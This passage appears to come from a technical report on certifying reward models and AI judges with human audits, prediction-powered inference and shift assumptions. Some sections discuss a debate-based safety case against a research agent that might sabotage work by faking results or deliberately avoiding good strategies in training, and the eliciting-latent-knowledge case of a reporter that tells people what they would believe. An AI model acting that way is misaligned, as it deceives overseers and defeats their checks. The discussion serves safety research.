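On separate test tasks, the actual rejection error in the first four rows ranged from 0.8 to 3.7 per cent across the versions of the judge the team checked. The team does not rely on the last two results, because its simulations covered only sets of 20 tasks or more. The main code-repair set had plenty of tasks, but the judge could hardly tell success from failure because the trajectories didn't show the hidden tests that determined whether each repair had succeeded. No test set had a certified release threshold at the 10 per cent budget, so people would still have to check every apparent success.

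Recalibrating the scores cannot raise any of these shares. The method sets its thresholds at quantiles of the scores, such as the lowest 30 per cent, so it depends only on the order of the trajectories, which temperature scaling doesn't change. A judge that certifies nothing would have to rank trajectories better to certify any. Even a strong general model may not rank them well enough on every task. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol certified 70 per cent on live websites but nothing on tool-use dialogues.

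The judge could also be used in a new domain without training labels from it. A version trained only on the other test sets certified 57.5 per cent of the live-website trajectories. The team then used it to reject further trajectories, treated those rejections as labels, and retrained it. The certified share rose to 58.5 per cent, the same as for a judge trained with 914 labels from the domain. But the certificate still required human labels from the target domain. The team used 175 labelled trajectories from live websites to set the thresholds and another 200 to test the result.

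### Spending labels on training or on testing

If the reward model fails its audit, the company could use the judgements it buys from surveyors either to improve the model or to find the pairs on which it is reliable. The company can't use the same judgement for both, because test pairs have to stay out of training.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared the two uses on questions about medical images. Five general-purpose models answered questions from three test sets, and nine methods scored how likely each answer was to be right. The goal was to find a threshold score above which, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 20 per cent of answers would be wrong. The labels came from language-model grading against reference answers rather than from clinicians.

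One of the confidence estimators was a small classifier, trained on ordinary photographs, that reads the model's internal state. With 1,000 labelled questions from SLAKE, a set about X-rays and other scans, the team certified 6.8 per cent of the answers when it used all the labels to set the threshold, and 37.6 per cent when it used half to retrain the classifier and half to set the threshold. On pathology images, with 2,500 labels, the team certified no answers by setting the threshold alone and 11.4 per cent by splitting the labels between the two uses.

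These figures pool the answers of all five models, whose accuracy on SLAKE ranged from 48 to 72 per cent. For one strong model with 500 labels, using all the labels to set the threshold certified 48.7 per cent of answers, compared with 5.1 per cent when the labels were split. The classifier already ranked that model's answers well, so the labels were more useful for setting the threshold. A company with a fairly accurate reward model and a small budget is probably in the same position.

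Small audits and strict limits certified very little. With 250 labels or fewer, the team could not certify any threshold for the five models together. With a 10 per cent limit, neither the even split nor the threshold-only method certified anything for the pooled answers, and with a 5 per cent limit nothing passed in any of 462 combinations. However, the underlying models were often wrong, and the inspection company would find certification easier if its reward model's error rate were close to 6 per cent.

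The study also tested two shortcuts. The first accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. It requires no labels, but for two of the classifiers, more than 20 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any. The second treats five models' answers to the same question as independent. For the same classifier, using all the available SLAKE calibration questions, this raised the certified share from 6.0 to 26.9 per cent. At the resulting threshold, the error rate averaged over questions was 20.9 per cent, just above the limit.

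### Auditing continuously

A certificate issued in advance covers one reward model and one pool of reports, but both will change as the company retrains its models and takes on new kinds of building. The company could instead audit continuously. Each week surveyors would judge a random sample, and the company would correct the mistakes they find, add the new labels to the training data and retrain the reward model.

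In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a general argument for this approach. He calls a situation low-stakes if only the average quality of decisions over a long period matters, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The developer can then train on decisions as they arise, without anticipating them. When the inputs change, the system does badly until it adapts, but the total harm is small because each decision matters little.

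The formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its developers want, within

O(d · k · √T)

Here T is the number of decisions, d is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before the system can learn from the latest data. Dividing by T shows that the average loss per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many decisions halve it. If the company scores 1,000 pairs between rounds of training and a wrong choice costs at most £20, then d × k is £20,000. If a wrong choice can bring down a ceiling and cost £500,000, then d × k is £500 million, which makes the bound too large to be useful to a company of ordinary size.

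Gradient descent, the standard training method, provably satisfies a bound of this form when the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so Christiano relies on a looser argument that they will behave similarly. The derivation assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was. He also warns that many small decisions can add up to serious harm if people don't understand them.

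Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debates in which one AI system argues for an answer, another challenges it, and human judgement, partly simulated by a model, settles the outcome. The argument has four steps:

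1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't do unacceptable damage.

The fourth step depends on counting errors. Suppose successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. If the agent has an error rate of ε and takes n actions before its environment is reset, it makes about nε errors, and the argument holds if reaching Z is very unlikely. With 1,000 actions, an error rate of 1 per cent and Z = 100, the agent would need to make ten times its expected number of errors to succeed. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, since they can't tell which errors the judges will miss. They also isolate each run so that errors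 can't accumulate across runs.

This plan requires far more than a weekly spot check, because debate evaluates every action. The paper concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". One major gap is that nobody knows how to rule out that an agent is deliberately avoiding good strategies in training so that training won't reinforce them.

Repeated audits also need different statistics. Suppose the company tests a fresh sample each week at 95 per cent confidence and accepts the reward model as soon as it passes. A model with a true error rate of 10 per cent could have up to a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten weeks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers bounds that hold whenever the auditor stops. The method also uses AI judges so that fewer human labels are needed. In its experiments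 the bounds stayed valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were highly correlated, and when all of them failed together on about 8 per cent of cases. Random selection of items for human review guarantees validity, so bad judges only increase the number of human labels needed.

### Rare and severe errors

Continuous auditing works badly when a single error can do serious harm. If surveyors check 2 per cent of the pairs, they will see, on average, one in 50 of the severe errors, and the company will have acted on the other 49. Retraining the model afterwards can't undo any resulting damage, such as a collapsed ceiling.

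An audit in advance has a similar problem with the 500 pairs in which one report omits a dangerous structural defect. A random audit of 200 pairs will include two of these on average and has a 13 per cent chance of including none. To certify a miss rate of at most 10 per cent on such pairs, the company must check at least 29 of them and find no errors. It would have to draw about 2,900 pairs at random to find that many.

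Defenders of audits reply that the sample doesn't have to be uniform. The company could write a program to flag every pair in which only one report mentions a structural defect. Suppose it flags 2,000 pairs, and these include 450 of the 500 dangerous ones. Surveyors would then find 29 dangerous pairs by judging about 130 flagged pairs, less than a twentieth of the number they would have to judge in a uniform sample.

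The company also has to audit the unflagged pairs and weight the two groups by their share of the batch. If the reward model makes 26 errors in 130 flagged pairs (20 per cent) and 12 in 200 others (6 per cent), the raw error rate is 11.5 per cent. But flagged pairs make up only 4 per cent of the batch, so the correct estimate is 0.04 × 20 + 0.96 × 6, or about 6.6 per cent.

Targeted sampling can also make the overall estimate more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which a language model rates every item and people rate more of the items where its ratings predict theirs poorly. The estimate remains valid even if the language model predicts human ratings badly, because the designer sets each item's chance of selection and can correct for it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups outputs by the model's own confidence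 before choosing which ones people check.

The company could do the same with its three confidence bins. If accuracy in each bin were the same as on advice, the best split of 200 judgements would be 57 in the least confident bin, 79 in the middle bin and 64 in the most confident bin, compared with 26, 44 and 130 in a proportional sample. The resulting estimate would be as precise as one from about 370 pairs drawn at random. If accuracy were different, the company would lose some of this gain, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

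Sampling by confidence does little to find severe errors that the reward model makes confidently, such as preferring the reassuring answer about a crack. To find these errors, the company needs to know what a severe error looks like. In the example, 50 dangerous pairs remain among the 48,000 that the program did not flag, about one in a thousand. A random check of 200 unflagged pairs would have a 19 per cent chance of including at least one. To show that severe errors affect less than 0.1 per cent of the unflagged pairs, surveyors would have to judge 2,995 of them without finding any.

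Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails when a few errors can cause great harm. They suggest applying the checks to an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out, and hope that human judges make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about trivial ones. Under the first suggestion, the inspection company would have a surveyor read every report on a building with a suspected structural defect before the client receives it.

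## Prediction-powered inference: combining a few human labels with many machine scores

A plain audit of 200 pairs of inspection reports doesn't use the other 49,800 pairs. An AI judge could compare the reports in every pair overnight, for far less than surveyors would charge. It would make mistakes, but the company can use the 200 audited pairs to estimate the judge's average error and correct for it. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this correction. Its advocates argue that it gives a tighter bound for the same number of surveyors' hours, and that a bad judge can't bias the result.

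The correction matters because uncorrected verdicts can make the better of two reward models look worse. Suppose the AI judge picks the wrong report in 7 per cent of pairs. One reward model is wrong on 6 per cent and a better one on 2 per cent, and the judge is also wrong on all of those pairs. The judge and a reward model disagree only when exactly one of the two is wrong. The judge therefore disagrees with the first model on 1 per cent of pairs and with the better one on 5 per cent, so the better model appears to have five times the error rate of the first.

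In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge ranks yes-or-no classifiers in reverse order of accuracy whenever the classifiers are right on everything the judge gets right. The effect is milder with real models, but the ranking of ten leading models on a test of general knowledge still changed a great deal when Llama 3 70B, which is 79 per cent accurate on that test, marked their answers.

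### The estimator

For each pair, let Y be 1 if the reward model chose the wrong report by a surveyor's standard, and 0 if it chose the right one. The error rate is the mean of Y. Let f be a machine's prediction of Y, which here is 1 if the AI judge disagrees with the reward model (a "flag") and 0 if it agrees. With n labelled pairs and N unlabelled ones, the estimate is

error rate ≈ (mean of f on the N unlabelled pairs) + (mean of Y − f on the n labelled pairs)

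The first term is the estimate from the judge alone. The second corrects it by the judge's average error, measured on the pairs that surveyors have also labeled. Because the company chose those pairs at random, the mean of f has the same expected value in both groups, so it cancels in expectation and leaves the mean of Y. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any f, even a useless one, provided nobody fitted f to the audit labels.

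Say the surveyors find 12 errors in the 200 pairs. The judge flags 18 of the 200, including 8 of the 12 errors, and it flags 9 per cent of the unlabelled pairs. The estimate is 9 + (6 − 9), or 6 per cent. Without labels, the company couldn't calculate the second term, so it would have only the judge's 9 per cent and no way of knowing how wrong that was.

The variance of the estimate has one part for each term:

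Variance = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

The first part is very small when N is 49,800. The second replaces Var(Y) / n, the variance of a plain audit, so the method helps only if Y − f varies less than Y. In this example, Var(Y) is 0.056, but the judge missed 4 errors and raised 10 false alarms, which makes Var(Y − f) higher, at 0.069. Although the judge picked the right report in 93 per cent of the audited pairs, using its scores makes the estimate less precise than a plain audit.

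### Giving the judge the right weight

A tuned version called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

error rate ≈ (mean of Y on labelled pairs) + λ × (mean of f on unlabelled pairs − mean of f on labelled pairs)

Setting λ = 0 gives a plain audit, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The formula uses the judge to check whether the audit sample was typical. If the judge flagged 11 per cent of the unlabelled pairs but only 9 per cent of the audited ones, the audit sample was probably easier than average, so the estimate should go up.

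The variance is a quadratic function of λ:

Var(Y) / n − 2λ Cov(Y, f) / n + λ² Var(f) × (1/n + 1/N)

Setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight and the smallest variance, where ρ is the correlation between Y and f:

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

Smallest variance = [Var(Y) / n] × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)]

With the best weight on the machine scores, the prediction-powered estimate never has a larger variance than a plain audit, which uses only the human labels. When the number of machine-scored outputs, N, is much larger than the number of human labels, n, the variance is close to Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / n, where Y is the human label and ρ is its correlation with the machine score. The n labels then give about the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) labels in a plain audit. A correlation of 0.3 increases this effective number of labels by only 10 per cent, 0.7 nearly doubles it, and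 0.9 multiplies it by about five.

In the company's audit, the best weight is 0.42 and the correlation is about 0.5. If the correlation is exactly 0.5, the 200 labels combined with the machine scores give as precise an estimate as about 267 labels alone. Under the normal approximation, the upper bound on the error rate falls from about 8.8 to 8.4 per cent. Achieving the same gain with labels alone would take 67 more judgements, or about 33 hours of surveyors' time.

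Both bounds rely on the normal approximation, so bad reward models pass slightly too often. The exact bound for 12 errors in 200 was 9.5 per cent, and the tuned estimate has no equally simple exact version. If the audit finds no errors, the estimated covariance and the best weight are both 0, so a company that hopes to certify its reward model with 29 error-free pairs gains nothing from the AI judge.

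Small audits also make λ unreliable, because the company has to estimate it from the same few labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) shrinks the estimated weight and allows for its sampling error. The accompanying software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The company's judge has a ρ² of about 0.25, so it is a doubtful case.

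### What can serve as the prediction

The company gains nothing by using the reward model's own choices as the predicted labels, even though the model has already compared all 50,000 pairs. The predicted error f records whether the reward model's choice differs from the predicted label, so if the two are always the same, f is 0 for every pair. Both terms containing f then vanish, leaving the company with a plain audit, however many pairs the reward model has scored.

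The prediction f has to contain some information about when the reward model is wrong. One source is the reward model's confidence. If the model is 80 per cent confident in a choice, f can be 0.2. When f is based on the average confidence in each of the three bins, its correlation with the actual errors on the company's 2,000 labelled pairs of advice is 0.43. If the correlation were the same for inspection reports, 200 labels would give about as much precision as 246 labels without the prediction.

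Using the reward model's confidence alongside human labels is much safer than using it in place of them. If the model is overconfident about inspection reports, the surveyors' verdicts correct the average, and λ shrinks if confidence no longer correlates with accuracy. The company may lose the extra precision, but its estimate doesn't become biased.

A second judge can do better if it makes different mistakes. If it also scores the reassuring answer about the crack above the window higher, it won't flag the pair. Reward models trained on the same preferences often share errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with their ensembles, so a judge trained on the company's own advice data would be a poor choice. The company also shouldn't train the judge on the audit labels, or try several judges on them and keep whichever gives the lowest bound.

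High agreement with surveyors is not enough either. A judge that always agreed with the reward model would be useless, even though it would match the surveyors on 94 per cent of the audited pairs, more than the judge in the example. Dorner and colleagues show more generally that the agreement rate puts no meaningful limit on the judge's bias or on the number of labels it can save.

### A limit of twice the labels

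Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the reward model being evaluated, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many machine scores it uses. The theorem applies when both the outcomes and the judge's verdicts are yes-or-no, and a slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives continuous scores.

The reason is easy to see with pairs of reports. Suppose the reward model is wrong on a share e of the pairs. In the judge's best case, it flags every one of these. That means it is right on all of them, so if it makes at least as many mistakes as the reward model, they must all be on other pairs, where the reward model is right. Each of these mistakes produces a false alarm. At least half of the flags are then false, and the squared correlation can't exceed

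ρ² = (1 − 2e) / [2 × (1 − e)]

This limit is always below one half. With an error rate of 6 per cent it is 0.47, so the 200 labels could be worth at most about 376. The limit does not apply to a judge that is nearly always wrong, because one could reverse its verdicts. It does apply to the judge in the example, which picked the wrong report in 14 of the 200 pairs, two more than the reward model. That judge fell far short of the limit because it missed a third of the errors.

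In experiments on the general-knowledge test and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that adding machine scores rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half. It did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

Cost can be a good reason for a company not to use a judge as its reward model, even when the judge is far better, since comparing 50,000 pairs once is cheaper than scoring every output during training. In that case the limit doesn't apply, and prediction-powered inference could save a lot of human work. It saves least when the reward model is already as good as any judge available.

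### Modelling the judge's mistakes

An older approach tries to learn how the judge errs. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction based on two error rates. For the company, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the reward model's errors that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its correct choices that the judge flags. The overall flag rate is then

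flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × error rate

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turned this into a test for certification. With the company's numbers, it works as follows.

1. Estimate the two rates from the labelled pairs. The judge flagged 8 of the 12 errors, so the TPR is 67 per cent. It flagged 10 of the 188 correct choices, so the FPR is 5.3 per cent.
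2. Find the flag rate that a reward model exactly at the 10 per cent bar would produce. This is 5.3 + 0.61 × 10, or about 11.5 per cent.
3. Lower this threshold to allow for chance. The variance is the sum of t(1 − t) / N, where t is the threshold from step 2, 0.1² × TPR(1 − TPR) / 12, and 0.9² × FPR(1 − FPR) / 188. Subtracting 1.645 times its square root leaves about 8.1 per cent.
4. Certify the reward model if the judge flags fewer of the unlabelled pairs than that. The judge flagged 9 per cent, so the reward model fails.

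The same reward model would pass under prediction-powered inference, or without any judge. The table compares upper bounds on its error rate at 95 per cent confidence, all calculated with the normal approximation. The central estimate is 6 per cent for every method.

| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Plain audit of 200 pairs | 8.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 9.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 8.4% |
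| Rogan–Gladen, judge's error rates estimated from the 200 pairs | 10.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen, judge's error rates known exactly | 6.3% |

Rogan–Gladen does badly here mainly because the company estimates the judge's FPR from only 188 pairs. That estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which the formula turns into an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the error rate. Feng and colleagues derived the condition under which their test beats a plain audit in large samples. For a reward model with a 6 per cent error rate and a 10 per cent bar, a judge that catches 90 per cent of errors meets that condition only if it flags no more than about 3 per cent of the correct choices.

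Feng and colleagues state in their abstract that the risk of certifying a bad model stays within the chosen level in finite samples. Their theorem gives a weaker guarantee, because it adds a term that shrinks only with the square root of the numbers of errors and correct choices in the labelled set. They acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare, and 12 is a small number of errors. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the test kept the risk at about 5 per cent. Prediction-powered inference usually certified more of the good models, but Feng and colleagues argue that explicit error rates help the user see what is wrong with a judge and choose a better one.

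In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, even untuned prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version has the smallest variance possible without further assumptions. In simulations with a judge that was right 60 per cent of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned version.

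They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they treated a random tenth of these as labelled. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged all the pairs. Over 1,000 random splits, 90 per cent intervals based on the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true preference rate in several cases. The tuned intervals contained it about 90 per cent of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

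These results are strong evidence that the judges needed correcting, but not that they were worth using. The normal formula would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The judges were too weak to add useful information, and on one model pair both were only slightly better than chance.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between the two approaches in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the failure rate and both judge error rates together, but keep each error rate within a range that the labelled data make plausible. With 8 of 12 errors caught, their method would restrict the company's TPR to between about 50 and 78 per cent. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, or 30 per cent in a version with separate rates for different levels of judge confidence. The gains were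 largest when labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias, which may be acceptable to someone who wants the best single estimate but is less so for a certificate, which has to limit the chance that the true error rate lies above the bound.

### Reusing the judge's error rates

The last row of the table shows why Rogan–Gladen remains tempting. If the company already knew the judge's error rates, the 49,800 machine verdicts would reduce the bound to 6.3 per cent with no new labels. The company might measure those rates once, on advice or on an earlier reward model, and then reuse them.

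Small differences in the rates can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the judge's FPR was 8 per cent on advice but is 5.3 per cent on inspection reports. With a flag rate of 9 per cent, using the advice figure gives an error rate of 1.7 per cent instead of 6 per cent. Retraining the reward model can cause the same problem even if the reports stay the same, because the TPR is the judge's accuracy on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong, and a new reward model gets different pairs wrong.

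In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this kind of reuse on exam questions with known answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge decided whether their reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the reused rates made Gemma look 33 points less accurate (95 per cent interval 19 to 49). The judge had accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's overall quality did not differ significantly between them, yet the reused rates still put Gemma 9 points behind with high confidence.

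Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels for both models, did better. It found no clear difference in mathematics and correctly put Gemma ahead in biology. But it estimated that lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that missed the true value. Fiedler used a single split of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets, so an unlucky sample could explain the miss.

Fiedler proved that prediction-powered inference reduces to the Rogan–Gladen estimator when it reuses labels from another model. To keep the estimate unbiased, λ, the weight on the judge's scores, must equal 1 / (TPR − FPR), which is larger for weaker judges. For the company, λ is 1.63 instead of 0.42, so any mismatch affects the estimate almost four times as much.

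### Labels and scores from other populations

Two extensions published in 2026 allow the data to come from different populations, under stated assumptions. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, deal with labelled items that are not a simple random sample. They weight each label by 1 / π(x), where π(x) is the probability that an item with features x receives a label, and apply the same weights when comparing the predictions on labelled and unlabelled items. Their method requires three things:

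- Among items with the same features, the chance of getting a label does not depend on what the label would be.
- Every kind of item has some chance of getting a label and some chance of not getting one.
- The analyst knows π(x), or estimates it with a correct model.

A company that designs its own audit can guarantee all three. In the targeted audit for structural defects, surveyors judged 130 of the 2,000 pairs that a program had flagged and 200 of the other 48,000. Each judgement in the first group stands for about 15 pairs, and each in the second for 240. The company could add an AI judge to this design and still get valid large-sample bounds. Zou and colleagues also extend the method from averages to ratios such as the true positive rate. If the audit contained enough dangerous pairs, the company could use this extension to estimate the share of them that the reward model gets wrong.

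The labels on advice don't meet these conditions. Inspection reports had no chance of being labeled, so the weights are infinite, as in weighted conformal prediction. The first condition would also rule out concept shift.

Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference*, borrow machine scores instead of human labels. Their method combines several machine-scored datasets, each with its own predictor, and corrects every one of them with the same labelled sample from the target task. It chooses the weights that make the final confidence region as small as possible. If the datasets come from the target population, it needs no assumption about shift. Otherwise it needs one of two:

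- Under covariate shift, the analyst must accurately estimate how much more common each input is in the target population.
- Under what they call domain shift, there must be a map that turns each source input into an equivalent target input, and another that approximately reverses it.

More reports from elsewhere would help the inspection company little, because it already has so many unlabelled pairs that an unlimited supply would lower its tuned bound by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. It could gain more by combining different predictors on the pairs it has. In one of the paper's examples, two predictors each capture a different part of what makes the labels vary, and weighting them equally halves the variance that remains from those two parts, compared with using either alone. The company might combine an AI judge that checks each report against the survey notes with another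 that looks for unsafe advice. It would still need surveyors to label a sample of the reports to correct for both judges' errors.

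## Can labels from other tasks settle anything about this one?

Transfer tests and uncertainty calibration apply human judgements from source tasks, such as advice, to the inspection reports without asking a surveyor. Advocates of the five routes disagree about whether this can be justified.

The main argument against it is a theorem by Garg and colleagues, who also devised Average Thresholded Confidence. Let p_s(x, y) describe how often each input x occurs with each right answer y in the source tasks. Let p_t(x) describe how often each input occurs in the target task, and let p_t(y | x) be the probability that y is the right answer to x there. Proposition 1 states that, for a classifier about which one assumes nothing, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if

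p_s(x, y), p_t(x) and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one p_t(y | x)

An answer is "identifiable" if unlimited data of the available kinds would determine it. Even with a billion judgements of advice and a billion unlabelled reports, the company would still need assumptions that determine the right choice for each pair of reports.

Suppose two versions of p_t(y | x) both fit everything the company knows. On the inputs where they differ, a classifier could always give an answer that is more likely under the first version than under the second. Its error rate would then be lower under the first version, so the company's data can't determine the classifier's accuracy.

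### Two worlds with the same data

Two possible worlds could have the same labelled advice, the same 50,000 unlabelled pairs of reports and the same scores from the company's reward model. In the matching world, surveyors would agree with the reward model on 47,000 pairs, so it is 94 per cent accurate. In the reversed world, surveyors would choose the report they reject in the matching world, so the reward model is 6 per cent accurate.

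None of the company's data depend on what surveyors would say about the reports. Any method that estimates accuracy from these data must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and in one of them that answer will be off by at least 44 points.

The same difficulty applies to certificates. A method that is valid at 95 per cent confidence accepts the reward model at most 5 per cent of the time in the reversed world. The data are the same in the matching world, so the method also accepts the model at most 5 per cent of the time there, even though the model easily meets the bar.

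A complete reversal is far-fetched, but if surveyors reversed only 2,001 of the 47,000 correct choices, the reward model would make 5,001 mistakes, one more than the company allows. A preference for caution about cracks could cause that many reversals.

A similar result holds for AI judges that report a probability. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that if the shift between source and target is unrestricted, every method that recalibrates a judge using source labels and unlabelled target data has a calibration error of at least 25 points in one of two indistinguishable worlds.

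### One set of data, two error rates

Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Their example compares covariate shift with label shift, another common assumption. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with a given answer look the same. During a flu epidemic, for instance, more patients have flu, but its symptoms don't change.

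In the example, x is a single number. It follows one bell curve when the right answer is 0 and another when the right answer is 1, and the target data mix the two curves in different proportions from the source data. The two assumptions lead to different formulas for the target error, each an average over source examples:

- Covariate shift: error = average of [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] × (1 if the classifier is wrong, 0 if right)
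- Label shift: error = average of [p_t(y) / p_s(y)] × (1 if the classifier is wrong, 0 if right)

Suppose the curves have centres at 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, with a 50:50 mix in the source and 80:20 in the target. A classifier that answers 1 whenever x is above 0.5 has a target error of 19 per cent under covariate shift and 26 per cent under label shift. Both assumptions fit the target inputs perfectly. (The two estimates can coincide, as they do here if the cut-off is exactly halfway between the curves.)

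The company can get an even larger discrepancy from its confidence scores. Of the 2,000 advice pairs, 400 have a confidence below 90 per cent. The reward model is wrong on 100 of these and on 20 of the other 1,600. Among the report pairs, 35 per cent have a confidence below 90 per cent.

- Suppose confidence has the same relation to accuracy on both tasks, as in covariate shift. Then 25 per cent of the less confident choices and 1.25 per cent of the others are wrong, for a total error of 9.6 per cent. (Using three confidence bins, as before, gives 10.4 per cent.)
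- Suppose instead that mistakes and correct choices each have the same spread of confidence on both tasks, as in label shift. On advice, 83.3 per cent of mistakes and 16.0 per cent of correct choices fall below 90 per cent confidence. To produce 35 per cent on the reports, the error rate must be (35 − 16.0) / (83.3 − 16.0), or about 28 per cent.

The label-shift calculation is the Rogan–Gladen formula, with low confidence in place of a judge's flag. It works well when its assumption holds. In a simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the true accuracy was 50 per cent on the test data and anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent on the labelled data. The estimate remained unbiased because the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers were the same in both datasets.

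Knowing what causes what can help the company choose an assumption, but that knowledge has to come from outside the data. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that label shift is a reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Rot in a joist causes the damp readings in the survey notes, so label shift might suit the question of whether a house has rot. But a surveyor's verdict on two reports depends on their text, which suggests covariate shift.

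### A bound with a missing term

A certificate only needs an upper limit on the error, which might seem easier to get than an exact figure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit of this kind. Let H be a class of models, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the source and target error rates of a model h in that class. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

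The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H can achieve.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
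2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ, adding everything up gives the bound.

The company can measure ε_S(h) on its labelled advice, and in principle it can estimate d from unlabelled pairs, with an allowance for sampling error. But it can't estimate λ without surveyors, because λ includes an error rate on inspection reports. Ben-David and colleagues mostly consider cases where λ is small, since otherwise no model does well on both tasks.

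In the reversed world, the reward model's error rate is 6 per cent on advice and 94 per cent on reports, so ½d and λ must add up to at least 88 points. The divergence d is the same in both worlds because it depends only on the inputs and on H. If ½d is 2 points, λ is at least 86 points in the reversed world. In the matching world λ is at most 12 points, because the reward model's error rate is 6 per cent on each task. To certify the model at 10 per cent, the company would have to know that λ is no more than 2 points.

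The company can't avoid the problem by choosing a more flexible class of models. Suppose H includes a model that copies the reward model on advice and reverses its choices on reports. The two never disagree on advice and always disagree on reports, so ½d is 100 points and the bound is useless in both worlds. A class of large neural networks probably includes such a model, because the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart.

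### Predicting approval and predicting truth

In the reversed world, surveyors and ordinary annotators have different standards. A reward model can also fail when the standard stays the same, if it has learned to predict human approval and people are sometimes wrong about what is true.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem using an AI system that guards a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what a camera will show. The developers add a "reporter", which uses the prediction model's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well in training:

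- A direct translator puts what the prediction model has inferred into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

If a thief tampers with the camera in a way no viewer could notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

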